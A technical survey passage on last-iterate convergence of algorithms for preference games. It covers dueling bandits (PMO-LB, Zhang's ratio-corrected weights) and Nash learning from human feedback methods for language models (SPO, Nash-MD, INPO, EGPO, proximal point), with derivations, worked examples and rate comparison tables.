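The simplest remedy is to explore a little in every round. Each player usually follows the equilibrium of the estimated matrix, but with probability α picks an item uniformly at random. Each pair then comes up at least (α/K)² of the time, so after t rounds the error in its margin is about K/(α√t). Exploration also adds about α to the gap. These two effects balance when α is about √K × t^(−1/4), and Hait and colleagues prove that the gap is then of the same order. Ignoring constants, a learner with ten items would still be exploring about 10% of the time after a million rounds.

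A dueling learner controls both positions, so it can explore more efficiently by showing a uniformly random pair in a fraction α of the rounds. Each pair then gets a share of at least α/K² instead of α²/K², and the same calculation gives a gap of order K^(2/3) × t^(−1/3). The gap still shrinks more slowly than t^(−1/2), because the learner uses as many exploratory duels on clearly weak items as on close contenders.

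### PMO-LB

In May 2026, Hait and colleagues reached the t^(−1/2) rate with an algorithm called PMO-LB, short for "phased minimax optimization with log-barrier regularization". It works in epochs of 1, 2, 4, 8, … rounds, so the first million rounds involve only 20 epochs. At the start of each epoch, the learner does the following:

1. It estimates each pair's margin by averaging the results of that pair's duels in the previous epoch. A pair with no duels gets an estimate of zero.
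2. It adds a term called a *log-barrier* to the estimated game and computes the equilibrium of the modified game.
3. It draws items from the equilibrium strategies until the epoch ends.

Write P̂ for the estimated matrix. If the row player uses strategy w and the column player uses u, the row player's payoff in the modified game is

sum of w(i) × P̂(i,j) × u(j) + γ × sum of log w(i) − γ × sum of log u(j).

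The logarithm of a probability tends to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero, so both players give every item a positive probability. The constant γ sets the strength of this effect and shrinks roughly as 1/√t. The modified game always has exactly one equilibrium, which standard optimisation methods can compute efficiently.

PMO-LB applies to every zero-sum game, so it estimates P(i,j) and P(j,i) separately. A dueling learner can pool the data for the two, because they describe the same contest with the positions swapped. The estimated matrix is then skew-symmetric, and swapping the players' strategies in the modified game flips the sign of the payoff. If (w,u) is an equilibrium, then (u,w) is too. The modified game has only one equilibrium, so both players have the same strategy, w.

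A short calculation shows what this strategy looks like. Let g(i) be item i's expected payoff against w in the estimated game. The strategy w maximises the sum of v(i) × g(i) + γ log v(i) over all strategies v. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one item to another brings no gain, so g(i) + γ/w(i) has the same value for every item. To find that value, average the expression over items drawn from w. The average of g(i) is zero because every strategy ties with itself, and the average of γ/w(i) is γK. Therefore

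g(i) = γ(K − 1/w(i)).

In the estimated game, a player who switches from w to item i gains this amount, which is always less than γK and is negative for any item with a probability below 1/K. Rearranging gives w(i) = γ/(γK − g(i)), so an item's probability falls roughly in inverse proportion to its loss. With three items and γ = 0.01, an item that loses to the strategy by 0.5 still appears 1.9% of the time. Entropy, a more common choice than the log-barrier, would make that item e^50 times less likely than one that ties with the strategy, so the learner would practically never see it.

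With the true A–B–C margins, the strategy approaches the equilibrium as γ shrinks:

| γ | A | B | C | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% | 33% | 44% | 0.145 |
| 0.01 | 16% | 47% | 37% | 0.018 |
| 0 | 17% | 50% | 33% | 0 |

PMO-LB handles the three-item obstacle without a precise estimate of ε. With γ = 0.01 and a tiny ε, it gives item 1 a probability of about 65%, item 2 about 1.5% and item 3 about 33%, for a gap of 0.03. Item 2's probability shrinks roughly as 1/√t, so items 2 and 3 are compared only about √t times in t rounds, which leaves an error of order t^(−1/4) in the estimate of ε. That is too imprecise to judge item 3 on its own. But item 2 loses to the whole strategy by about 0.65 because of item 1, and a small error in ε barely affects that margin.

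### Why estimation errors do little harm

To bound the gap in the real game, we have to add the estimation error to g(i). Suppose the learner used strategy v in the previous epoch. The pair (i,j) then came up with probability at least v(i) × v(j) in each round, so the error in its estimated margin is at most

β/√(v(i) × v(j)),

where β is about 1/√t, up to a logarithmic factor. Suppose also that no item's probability has grown by more than a factor of 16K since the previous epoch. After averaging over the opponent's items, the true gain from switching to item i is at most

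γK − γ/w(i) + 16K^(3/2) × β/√w(i).

The last term is large for a rare item because the learner has little data on it, but the negative term grows faster as w(i) shrinks. The sum of the three terms is at most γK + 64K³β²/γ for every w(i). PMO-LB sets γ = 16Kβ, which makes this bound 20K²β for each player, or 40K²β for the duality gap. The gap is therefore of order K²/√t, up to logarithmic factors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the guarantee holds in all rounds simultaneously.

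The factor of 16K needs its own proof, which Hait and colleagues call the most technical part of their analysis. If an item could jump from being very rare to being common, the learner would be relying on an item it had hardly tested. To measure the change between epochs, define Q as the sum over items of

w(i)/v(i) + v(i)/w(i) − 2.

An item whose probability grew by a factor of 16K would add at least 14K to Q by itself, so it is enough to show that Q stays below 14K.

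Writing the formula for g(i) in both epochs and subtracting one from the other gives

Q = sum of (w(i) − v(i)) × (new g(i)/new γ − old g(i)/old γ).

If γ and the estimated matrix stayed the same, the right-hand side would be zero by skew-symmetry. But γ can fall by a factor of up to √2 per epoch, which contributes an amount proportional to K. The estimated margins also change, but only those for pairs the learner rarely showed can change much. The proof shows by induction that Q is at most 7K, using the limit on earlier jumps to control the errors in both sets of estimates. The induction starts from the uniform strategy, where every item has probability 1/K, so no item's probability can grow by more than a factor of K.

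The guarantee is very loose at realistic run lengths. With three items and 95% confidence, the bound stays above 2, the largest possible gap, until about round 17 million. The theorem also requires a large γ, which is still about 0.25 at that point. In the A–B–C game, the learner would then choose A, B and C with probabilities of about 29%, 32% and 39%. That strategy has a gap of 0.22, compared with 0.27 for the uniform strategy. A practical version would need a smaller γ. However, Hait and colleagues report that PMO-LB beat five other methods in simulated security games.

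The guarantee also worsens quickly as K grows. Ignoring constants, independent uniform exploration has the better guarantee until about round K⁶, which is 10⁶ for 10 items and 10¹² for 100. Hait and colleagues suspect that the K² factor is larger than necessary.

### Playing a running average

Cai and colleagues found another approach, which converts an algorithm so that its running average becomes the current strategy. The original algorithm runs in the background and produces an auxiliary strategy at each step, while the player uses the average of all auxiliary strategies so far.

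Because payoffs are linear, the player can use subtraction to recover each item's payoff against the opponent's latest auxiliary strategy. The background algorithm therefore receives the same payoffs as if it were playing the game itself and, by induction, produces the same strategies. With exact payoffs and optimistic multiplicative weights, the current strategy's gap after T steps is of order (log K)/T.

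When results are noisy, recovering the payoffs also multiplies the errors by the number of steps. Cai and colleagues compensate by repeating step s for about K × s⁴ rounds and choosing a uniformly random item in a fraction 1/s of them. Each item then appears at least about s³ times, so its estimated payoff is off by about s^(−3/2). Multiplying by s gives an error of about s^(−1/2), small enough to keep the gap after T steps at order 1/T, up to logarithmic factors. But T steps take about K × T⁵ rounds, so the gap after t rounds is only of order (K/t)^(1/5).

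### Ratio-corrected exponential weights

*Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026), which appeared four months after PMO-LB, combines averaging with knowledge of both items. The learner again plays an average of auxiliary strategies. It reweights the result of each duel to estimate what would have happened if the two auxiliary strategies had played each other, rather than recovering payoffs by subtraction.

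For each of the two positions, the learner keeps a played strategy w and an auxiliary strategy q. The ratio q(i)/w(i) shows how much more often the auxiliary strategy would choose item i. A round has five steps:

1. Add up the ratios of all items in both positions, and call the total S. Set the round's weight a to K/S, or to 1 if K/S is larger than 1.
2. Draw one item from each played strategy and run the duel.
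3. Give the losing item i an estimated loss of 1/w(i), multiplied by the winning item's ratio in the other position. All other items get zero.
4. Move each played strategy towards its auxiliary strategy by setting new w = (τw + aq)/(τ + a), where τ is the total weight so far.
5. Multiply each q(i) by e^(−η × a × estimated loss) and by old w(i)/new w(i). Then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.

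Dividing by w(i) in step 3 corrects for how rarely item i appears, as in Exp3. The winner's ratio replaces the opponent's played strategy with its auxiliary one. A small extra term in the denominator, omitted here, stops the estimates from becoming extremely large.

These estimates are noisy when the auxiliary strategy q gives high probability to items that the learner's strategy w rarely selects. The noise depends on D, the sum of q(i)²/w(i), which equals 1 when q and w are equal. If q gives probability ½ to an item that w selects only 1% of the time, that item alone adds 25 to D.

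The *ratio correction*, old w(i)/new w(i), controls this noise. Up to a common factor that rescaling removes, it divides q(i) by 1 + (a/τ) × q(i)/w(i), so it reduces an item's probability more when q(i)/w(i) is higher. This adds a negative term proportional to aD/(ητ) to the regret bound. The choice of a in step 1 limits the noise's contribution to the bound to order ηKaD, which the negative term cancels completely if η²Kτ is small enough.

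The correction can also hold back a good item, but this adds little to the regret. For any fixed item i, the product of the corrections over many rounds reduces to the first value of w(i) divided by the last, which contributes only a logarithm to the regret bound.

The learner works in phases that each at least halve the guaranteed gap. Suppose a phase starts from played strategies with a gap of at most e. They get an initial weight proportional to K/e², up to logarithms, and the phase ends once the auxiliary strategies have contributed three times that weight. By then the average of the auxiliary strategies has a gap of at most e/12. The played strategies are one quarter starting point and three quarters auxiliary average, so their gap is at most

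e/4 + (3/4) × e/12 = 5e/16.

During the phase, the gap never exceeds 5e/4, because the starting strategies still carry enough weight while the auxiliary ones are inaccurate.

Zhang proves that rounds with tiny weights a lengthen a phase by at most a logarithmic factor. The weight a is small only when the auxiliary strategies put a lot of probability on rarely shown items. Step 4 then makes those items more common by a noticeable proportion, which can't happen many times before they stop being rare.

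Halving the gap makes a phase about four times as long, so the last few phases take up most of the run. Reaching a gap of e takes about K/e² rounds, so the gap after t rounds is of order √(K/t) · (log(Kt/δ))^(3/2). With probability at least 1 − δ, this bound holds for all rounds simultaneously.

Each round takes time and memory proportional to K. With 1,000 items, the learner stores a few thousand numbers, while PMO-LB needs estimates for 499,500 pairs. However, PMO-LB does much less computation in most rounds, because it solves a new game only about 20 times in the first million rounds.

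The constants are again very large. With three items and 95% confidence, the first phase lasts at least 8.7 million rounds and is meant only to reduce the guaranteed gap from 2 to 1. The theorem shows how the gap scales with K and t, but the settings in its proof would be a poor guide for running a real service.

### The best possible rate and its regret

No algorithm can improve on √(K/t) by more than logarithmic factors in every zero-sum game. Zhang derives this from games in which the column player's choice doesn't affect the payoff, so the row player faces an ordinary bandit problem with K arms. A preference matrix can't have this form unless every pair is tied, because skew-symmetry forces all the margins to be zero.

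The limit still applies to preference games because of a lower bound on regret. In the earlier example, where one item beats all the others by √(K/T) and the others tie, regret must be of order √(KT). A learner whose gap shrank faster than √(K/t) would have lower regret, which is impossible.

Summing half the gap over the rounds, as before, turns Zhang's convergence rate into a regret bound, even if the two positions use different strategies. If the gap is at most C√(K/t), then

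best-response regret ≤ ½ × C√K × 2√T = C√(KT).

Here C includes the logarithmic factors. With 100 items, ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound is 10 times smaller than the earlier bound for the optimistic method (K√T) and 100 times smaller than the one for MinMaxDB (√(K³T)). Summing PMO-LB's rate over T rounds gives K²√T, so its guarantee is stronger than the optimistic method's for each round but weaker for total regret.

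### Comparison with methods that don't see the opponent

Several algorithms converge when each player sees only its own item and the result. Cai and colleagues compare their averaging method with their own 2023 method, which uses mirror descent to adjust a strategy in small steps while penalising large changes. The 2023 method's gap is of order √K × t^(−1/8) with high probability and √K × t^(−1/6) on average. In *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, Fiegel and colleagues combine mirror descent with a log-barrier whose strength declines over time. Their gap is of order t^(−1/4), but they don't state how the bound depends on K. Zhang works out from their proof that a factor of K² is enough.

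The table lists guarantees that hold with high probability in every round. The round counts are for ten items and omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Sees both items? | Gap at round t | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent (2023) | no | √K × t^(−1/8) | 10^12 | 10^20 |
| Running average, Cai and colleagues (2025) | no | (K/t)^(1/5) | 10^6 | 10^11 |
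| Log-barrier mirror descent, Fiegel and colleagues (2026) | no | K² × t^(−1/4) | 10^12 | 10^16 |
| Independent uniform exploration, Hait and colleagues (2026) | yes | √K × t^(−1/4) | 10^6 | 10^10 |
| PMO-LB, Hait and colleagues (2026) | yes | K²/√t | 10^6 | 10^8 |
| Ratio-corrected weights, Zhang (2026) | yes | √(K/t) | 1,000 | 100,000 |

Log-barrier mirror descent has a faster rate in t than the running average, but with ten items its guarantee requires more rounds to reach either gap in the table. The K² factor may be an artefact of the proof, so the algorithm could do much better than its guarantee.

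*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also proves a t^(−1/4) convergence rate. Its players choose from general convex sets and observe the exact average payoff of their mixed strategies. A dueling learner sees only one noisy comparison between two drawn items, so the results aren't directly comparable.

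### What the proofs assume

PMO-LB and Zhang's algorithm both require a fixed preference matrix. PMO-LB discards old data but keeps the same strategy throughout an epoch, and the epoch in progress at round one million lasts 524,288 rounds. If preferences changed early in that epoch, the learner would keep using an outdated strategy for hundreds of thousands of duels. Zhang's phases never return to a larger gap, so a change in preferences could invalidate the starting point of every later phase. Sparring's regret bound allows for such changes.

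The theorems also assume a finite list of items. A bound of √(K/t) is useful only when the number of duels, t, is well above the number of items, K, and a language model has far more possible answers than anyone could compare. Each prompt is a separate game, so a service would have to collect thousands of comparisons for every prompt, even ignoring the large constants. PMO-LB is related to FALCON, an algorithm for contextual bandits, but PMO-LB's convergence proof doesn't cover contexts.

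Finally, each duel's result must be an independent sample with the correct mean for that pair, whatever happened earlier. The proofs allow any result between −1 and 1, including 0 for a tie. Repeated judgments from the same people can violate the sampling assumption. If ten raters supplied all the comparisons in an epoch, more duels would estimate those ten people's preferences more precisely, but these could still differ substantially from the preferences of the service's users.

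## Convergence theorems for language-model policies

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^1000 possible answers of 200 tokens. A bound like √(K/t) is useless when K is this large. The convergence theorems for language models avoid this problem mainly by assuming that the learner has far more information than single comparisons provide.

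### The game over answers

In the game that Munos and colleagues call *Nash learning from human feedback*, each player chooses a policy, which gives a distribution over answers for every prompt. The payoff is the average margin over prompts, and the aim is to find the policy w with the best worst case:

maximise over w the minimum over u of the average of P(w,u) over prompts.

If we can set a policy's distribution freely for each prompt, the game splits into a separate game for each prompt, so the formulas below leave the prompt out. We can't do this with a neural network, because changing its weights to improve one answer also changes others. A random mixture of two networks also usually isn't a network of the same kind. The minimax theorem needs such mixtures, so it doesn't guarantee an equilibrium among single networks.

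The payoffs usually come from a *preference model*, a network that takes a prompt and two answers and outputs the probability that a person prefers the first. Munos and colleagues suggest starting from a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers, then training it on human comparisons. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the preference model's output for a pair depends only on people's preferences between those two answers, whereas a score fitted to each answer also depends on which other answers were in the training data.

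With limited data, the preference model is less reliable for unfamiliar answers. It may also favour whichever answer comes first, a bias that Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) note in *Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*. This bias breaks skew-symmetry. Averaging the model's judgments over both orders restores skew-symmetry but doubles the computation.

### One policy playing itself

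Two separate learners would need two large models in memory, and training networks against each other is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues show by induction that one learner is enough. Start two copies of the same deterministic algorithm from the same strategy. By skew-symmetry, each item earns the same payoff for either player, so both copies make the same update and still agree in the next round. A single copy can therefore use its own current strategy as the opponent. (If the algorithm is randomised, the copies must share their random draws.)

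Both copies have the same regret, so by the earlier identity the average strategy's gap is 2/T times that regret. For language models, the method of Swamy and colleagues, *self-play preference optimisation* (SPO), becomes multiplicative weights:

new w(i) ∝ w(i) × e^(η × P(i,w)),

where ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The win rate against the current policy acts as a reward that changes as the policy does.

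With exact payoffs and a suitable step size η, the average policy's gap is at most √(8 log K / T). For 10^1000 answers, this bound falls to 0.1 after about 1.8 million updates, whereas a rate of √(K/t) would take 10^1002 duels to reach the same gap. If the learner starts from a trained model μ instead of the uniform policy, log(1/μ(i)) replaces log K in the bound on how far answer i can beat the average policy. The guarantee is then stronger against answers that μ gives more often.

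The large saving comes from using exact payoffs, since each update uses the win rate of every possible answer. Swamy and colleagues also analyse learning from single comparisons, using Exp3-style estimates and some uniform exploration. The gap still shrinks as 1/√T, but the earlier lower bound implies that the constant must again depend on the number of possible answers.

SPO is easier to run if the learner freezes its policy while people label a batch of comparisons, and average regret still tends to zero as long as the batches are smaller than order √T. The practical version also returns the checkpoint that does best on validation data instead of the average policy, but the theorem doesn't cover that choice.

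### What a penalty does to the equilibrium

Developers usually want the trained model to stay close to a reference model μ, partly because the preference model is more reliable for the kinds of answers that μ gives. Munos and colleagues therefore charge each player for moving away from it. Write KL(w,μ) for the Kullback–Leibler divergence from w to μ. The penalised payoff is

P(w,u) − τ × KL(w,μ) + τ × KL(u,μ).

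The constant τ sets the strength of the penalty. (The papers mostly use win probabilities as payoffs, so their τ is half as large.) The penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, and it satisfies

w(i) ∝ μ(i) × e^(P(i,w)/τ).

In the A–B–C game, A beats B by 0.4, B beats C by 0.2 and C beats A by 0.6. With a uniform reference, solving the equation gives:

| τ | A | B | C | Gap in the original game |
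|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 16.4% | 49.4% | 34.3% | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 16.4% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 0.033 |
| 1 | 30.4% | 32.0% | 37.7% | 0.24 |

The bias is small at τ = 0.1, where B wins 50.8% of its duels with the policy. It grows when the reference puts little probability on an item that the equilibrium includes. If the reference gives B 10% and A and C 45% each, the policy at τ = 0.1 gives A 8%, B 34% and C 57%. The gap is then 0.16, and B wins 54% of its duels with the policy.

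Taking logarithms in the equilibrium equation and averaging over w gives the exact margin by which item i beats the policy:

P(i,w) = τ × [log(w(i)/μ(i)) − KL(w,μ)].

This is at most τ × log(1/μ(i)). With a uniform reference, the gap is therefore at most 2τ log K. For long answers, the bound may be vacuous. If the reference gives an answer probability e^(−200), then at τ = 0.1 the bound is 20, while no margin can exceed 1. At the same τ, an answer that beats the policy by 0.5 is only about 150 times more likely, relative to its reference probability, than one that ties, so an answer with reference probability e^(−200) would still almost never appear.

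### Nash-MD

Multiplicative weights circles outwards in the A–B–C game, but a penalty can pull it back in. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, first moves the current policy towards the reference and then improves it against this mixed policy m:

- m(i) ∝ w(i)^(1−ητ) × μ(i)^(ητ)
- new w(i) ∝ m(i) × e^(η × P(i,m))

To see why this converges, let w* be the penalised equilibrium and follow the divergence KL(w*, w):

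- Moving towards the reference gives KL(w*,m) ≤ (1 − ητ) × KL(w*,w) + ητ × [KL(w*,μ) − KL(m,μ)].
- Improving against m then changes the divergence by at most −η × P(w*,m) + η²/2, because m ties with itself.
- Apart from η²/2 and the first term, everything adds up to −η times the penalised payoff of w* against m. That payoff is never negative, since w* is an equilibrium of a game with value zero.

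What remains is

KL(w*, new w) ≤ (1 − ητ) × KL(w*,w) + η²/2.

The game still pushes the policy outwards by an amount of order η², but the penalty shrinks the distance by a fraction ητ. With small enough steps, the shrinkage is larger than the outward push.

Munos and colleagues prove an inequality of this form with a larger constant. With step sizes of 2/(τ(t+2)), the divergence after T updates is at most 32/(τ²(T+1)). This bound holds for the last iterate and does not depend on the number of answers or the smallest reference probability. But the iterates converge to the penalised equilibrium, and at τ = 0.1 the bound takes 320,000 updates to fall to 0.01.

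For neural networks, Munos and colleagues replace the exact update with a policy gradient and make the mixing proportion a separate setting. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the resulting range of methods, from one where the policy plays against itself to one where it always plays against the model that generated the data.

### INPO: a loss for single comparisons

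Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, use nearly the same update, but the policy plays itself instead of the mixture:

new w(i) ∝ w(i)^(1−ητ) × μ(i)^(ητ) × e^(η × P(i,w)).

The algorithm, INPO, doesn't need to estimate an answer's win rate P(i,w) separately. It draws pairs of answers from the current policy w, has each pair compared, and fits the next policy v by minimising the average of

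[log(v(a)/v(b)) − (1−ητ) × log(w(a)/w(b)) − ητ × log(μ(a)/μ(b)) − η]²,

where a is the winner and b the loser. This works because the opponent in each pair is itself a random draw from w. One result is a very noisy measurement of an answer's win rate against w, but the noise averages out. With unlimited comparisons, the minimiser is exactly the update above. The argument fails if the pairs come from an old policy, so each iteration needs fresh answers.

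The average policy's gap in the penalised game shrinks as 1/√T, and the last policy's divergence from the penalised equilibrium shrinks as 1/T. Both theorems assume exact updates and a bound on |log(w(i)/μ(i))| for every answer. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) object in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* that the INPO paper never verifies this bound.

The limit holds for exact updates that start from the reference. Each update multiplies the spread between the largest and smallest values of log(w(i)/μ(i)) by 1 − ητ, then adds at most 2η, so the spread never exceeds 2/τ. This guarantee does not extend to a network fitted to a finite sample.

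### EGPO: looking one step ahead

EGPO, Zhou and colleagues' own method, makes each update twice. It first takes a trial step with the INPO formula. It then goes back to w and takes the real step, using payoffs against the trial policy w′:

new w(i) ∝ w(i)^(1−ητ) × μ(i)^(ητ) × e^(η × P(i,w′)).

With exact payoffs, the divergence from the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ per update. This constant percentage decrease is called *linear convergence*, and it is eventually faster than any 1/T rate. But the theorem requires a step size η no larger than about 1/(4K), where K is the number of possible answers. With τ = 0.1, the bound halves about every 98 updates for three answers and about every 28 million updates for a million answers.

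The analysis also covers noisy payoffs, which leave an error that further updates can't remove. If the noise in each answer's estimated margin is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ² (so its variance is at most σ²), the remaining divergence is at most 2σ² × log(3K)/τ. One duel per answer gives σ² = 1, so for three items at τ = 0.1 the bound is 44, which is too large to be useful. Reducing the bound to 0.01 takes about 4,400 duels per answer for each set of payoffs, and EGPO needs two sets per update.

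With exact payoffs, EGPO can also approach the original equilibrium. Zhou and colleagues use a uniform reference and a penalty proportional to ε/log K, which keeps the bias below the target gap ε. With the largest step size the theorem allows, EGPO then takes on the order of K/ε updates, up to logarithmic factors.

### Converging without a penalty

Optimistic multiplicative weights needs no reference model. Its update is

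new w(i) ∝ w(i) × e^(η × [2P(i,w) − P(i,previous w)]).

Near the A–B–C equilibrium, with η = 0.1, each lap ends about 6% closer to the equilibrium, instead of 6% further away as with ordinary multiplicative weights.

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the current policy converges linearly to an equilibrium of the original game. Linear convergence begins after an initial period whose length is at most polynomial in the game's constants. The best earlier result depended exponentially on those constants and required a unique equilibrium. The new bound can still be large, because its main term grows as the sixth power of 1/ε, where ε is the smallest probability in the equilibrium that the algorithm approaches.

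The theorem requires an equilibrium that uses every answer, which Chen and colleagues call a natural assumption. The assumption is implausible for language models because the equilibrium would have to include gibberish. It also fails when a game has an even number of answers and a unique equilibrium, because a unique equilibrium uses an odd number of answers. In a game with 11 answers where coin tosses decide the preferences, the equilibrium uses every answer with a probability of only 1 in 1,024.

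| Method | What converges | Rate with exact payoffs | Which equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | average policy | gap of order √(log K / T) | original |
| Nash-MD | last policy | divergence of order 1/(τ²T) | penalised |
| INPO | last policy | 1/T, if log ratios stay bounded | penalised |
| EGPO | last policy | linear, with steps of order 1/K | penalised, or original with a tiny penalty |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | last policy | linear after an initial period | original, if some equilibrium uses every answer |

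### Gradient steps on a network

Nash-MD and INPO define each new policy as the exact solution of an optimisation problem, but training a network only takes some gradient steps towards it, and the errors can build up over many updates. Zhou and colleagues show that each half of an EGPO update is equivalent to a single gradient step on a squared loss, so there is no inner problem to solve. However, the equivalence requires a separate parameter for every answer and pairs drawn uniformly from all possible answers. Uniform sampling would almost always produce meaningless text, so their language-model experiments approximated it by sampling more randomly from the current model.

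Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse the gradient steps directly. Their learner draws answers i and j from the current policy, sees a result r of +1 if i wins or −1 if it loses, and changes the network's parameters in proportion to

[∇log w(i) − ∇log w(j)] × [r − τ × (log(w(i)/μ(i)) − log(w(j)/μ(j)))].

The first bracket is the direction that makes i more likely relative to j. The second is positive if i won by more than enough to justify moving further from the reference. This needs only one comparison per pair of answers and gives the same gradients, up to scaling and clipping, as the popular Online IPO training loss.

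Tiapkin and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to the penalised equilibrium with high probability. The proof doesn't require a separate parameter for every answer, but it assumes that a policy far from its best reply always has a large gradient. Earlier work found that this assumption can fail, even for simple policies, unless something keeps the smallest probabilities from getting too close to zero.

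The penalty must also be strong enough, because the opponent changes as fast as the learner, and a step that improves the policy against the current opponent also changes the best reply. In addition, the batches must grow in proportion to the number of updates so far. Ignoring constants, 10,000 updates would take on the order of 100 million comparisons, which is feasible with a preference model but not with human raters.

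The *proximal point* method removes the condition on the penalty. It solves a sequence of easier games, each with a second penalty, of strength λ, for moving away from the previous solution w_k. The next policy w satisfies

w(i)^(τ+λ) ∝ μ(i)^τ × w_k(i)^λ × e^(P(i,w)).

Once w stops changing, w_k equals w and the second penalty cancels, so w is the equilibrium of the original penalised game. If each game is solved exactly, a calculation like the one for Nash-MD shows that the divergence shrinks by a factor of at least (τ+λ)/λ per game, which is a fall of at least 20% when τ = 0.1 and λ = 0.4. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that the last policy still converges when gradient steps solve each game only approximately. Their practical version, Nash Prox, replaces w_k with a network whose parameters are a running average of past ones, so it never solves a game completely.

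### A preference model with few parameters

A learner can't measure the margin between every pair of answers, but it can assume that the margins follow a simple pattern. Lee and colleagues use the *generalised bilinear preference model*, which describes each answer i by a list of d numbers, φ(i). The probability that i beats j is an increasing function of

φ(i)ᵀ Θ φ(j),

where Θ is an unknown skew-symmetric matrix of low rank. Bradley–Terry is a special case, but this model can also represent cycles.

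Two numbers per answer are enough to represent the A–B–C game. If A has coordinates (1, 0), B has (0, 0.4) and C has (−0.5, −0.6), then x(i)y(j) − y(i)x(j) gives the margin of i over j for all three pairs. The equilibrium weights of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3 are the only ones that put the average point at (0, 0), which ties with every answer. Bradley–Terry instead places every answer on a line, at (score, 1), so the same formula gives the difference between the scores.

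Lee and colleagues prove that, with a penalty, the gap shrinks with the square of the estimation error. The argument is short for the penalty used here. Let w be the penalised equilibrium of the estimated game, and let e be the largest error in any answer's estimated margin against w. For a rival policy u, let D be the sum of the absolute differences between its probabilities and those of w.

- In the estimated game, u's penalised payoff against w is −τ × KL(u,w), which is at most −τD²/2.
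- Using the true margins adds at most eD. Both matrices are skew-symmetric, so w ties with itself in either game, and only the difference between u and w matters.
- The true penalised payoff is therefore at most eD − τD²/2, which is never more than e²/(2τ).

A rival close to w can gain little from the errors, and a distant one loses more to the penalty than it gains. With τ = 0.1 and an error of 0.01, no rival gains more than 0.0005, compared with 0.01 without the penalty.

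This improvement applies only to the penalised game. In the original game, answer i can gain up to e²/(2τ) + τ × log(1/μ(i)), where the second term is the bias from the penalty. Choosing τ to minimise this sum gives e × √(2 log(1/μ(i))), which is again proportional to e.

Regret also grows more slowly when it depends on the squared error. If the error after t comparisons is about 1/√t, its square is about 1/t, and these squares add up to about log T over T rounds. Lee and colleagues' greedy algorithm has penalised regret of order d⁴(log T)²/τ, though the bound covers only one of the two answers shown in each round. An earlier bound for greedy sampling contained a factor of e^(9/τ), which is about 10^39 at τ = 0.1 in the paper's units. Lee and colleagues also analyse a method that explores first and then commits to one policy, with regret of order √(rT/τ), where 2r is the maximum rank of Θ.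 The number of features doesn't appear directly in this bound.

Both algorithms learn from single comparisons, as a dueling bandit does, but they must also compute the exact equilibrium of each estimated game over all prompts. They also assume that a known exploration policy produces answers whose features vary by at least C in every direction. Both regret bounds grow as C shrinks. If there are d features and each feature vector has length at most 1, the variation in all d directions adds up to at most 1, so C can't exceed 1/d and the number of features affects both bounds through C.

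Without deliberate exploration, a penalised learner may take a very long time to find good answers, because it draws its comparisons from its own policy and so rarely tests answers that the reference rarely gives. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard iterative methods can become exponentially less efficient as 1/τ grows. One of the paper's remedies, which chooses policies specifically to explore, has regret of order log T but relies on additional optimisation oracles, which are procedures that solve hard subproblems on request.

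### When the estimated preferences are wrong

A learner can query a fixed preference model millions of times and so estimate its payoffs almost exactly. The theorems then guarantee convergence to an equilibrium of the model's game, which may differ from the game that people's preferences define. If every estimated margin is within e of the true one, no answer can beat the model's equilibrium by more than e among real people. But this bound requires the estimates to be accurate for every possible rival, including answers unlike anything in the training data. Fresh human comparisons avoid this problem, but each one gives the learner only a single noisy result.

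*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) includes uncertainty about preferences in the game. The opponent chooses both a rival policy and the true preferences, which can be any table of win probabilities whose total KL divergence from the estimate is at most ρ. Because all pairs share this limit, the opponent can concentrate the changes on the pairs where they most harm the learner's policy.

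Suppose the estimated probability that answer A beats answer B is 52%, and the true value could be from 48% to 56%. (Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% confidence interval this wide after about 1,150 comparisons.) The ordinary equilibrium always picks A, which wins only 48% of duels in the worst case. If we ignore the penalty, the robust policy picks A 75% of the time and wins at least 48.5% of duels. It can't guarantee 50% because the game is no longer symmetric.

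The exact robust problem is computationally hard in general, so Ahmed and colleagues replace it with a four-player approximation. The players are the policy, its rival, the adversarial preferences, and a penalty weight on moving those preferences away from the estimate. With exact payoffs, the players' average strategies converge at a rate of 1/√T. The approximation never overstates the worst-case value, but it may understate it by up to ρ times the smallest penalty weight allowed. The convergence proof requires that smallest weight to be at least 1/(4τ). With τ = 0.1 in the paper's units, the understatement in the A and B example could be up to 0.008, which is more than the 0.005 that the robust policy gains.

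## Measured comparisons and the frequency of cycles

The equilibrium differs most from a ranking by scores when no single item beats all the others. Researchers usually look for cycles, but a cycle matters to the equilibrium only if it occurs among the best items.

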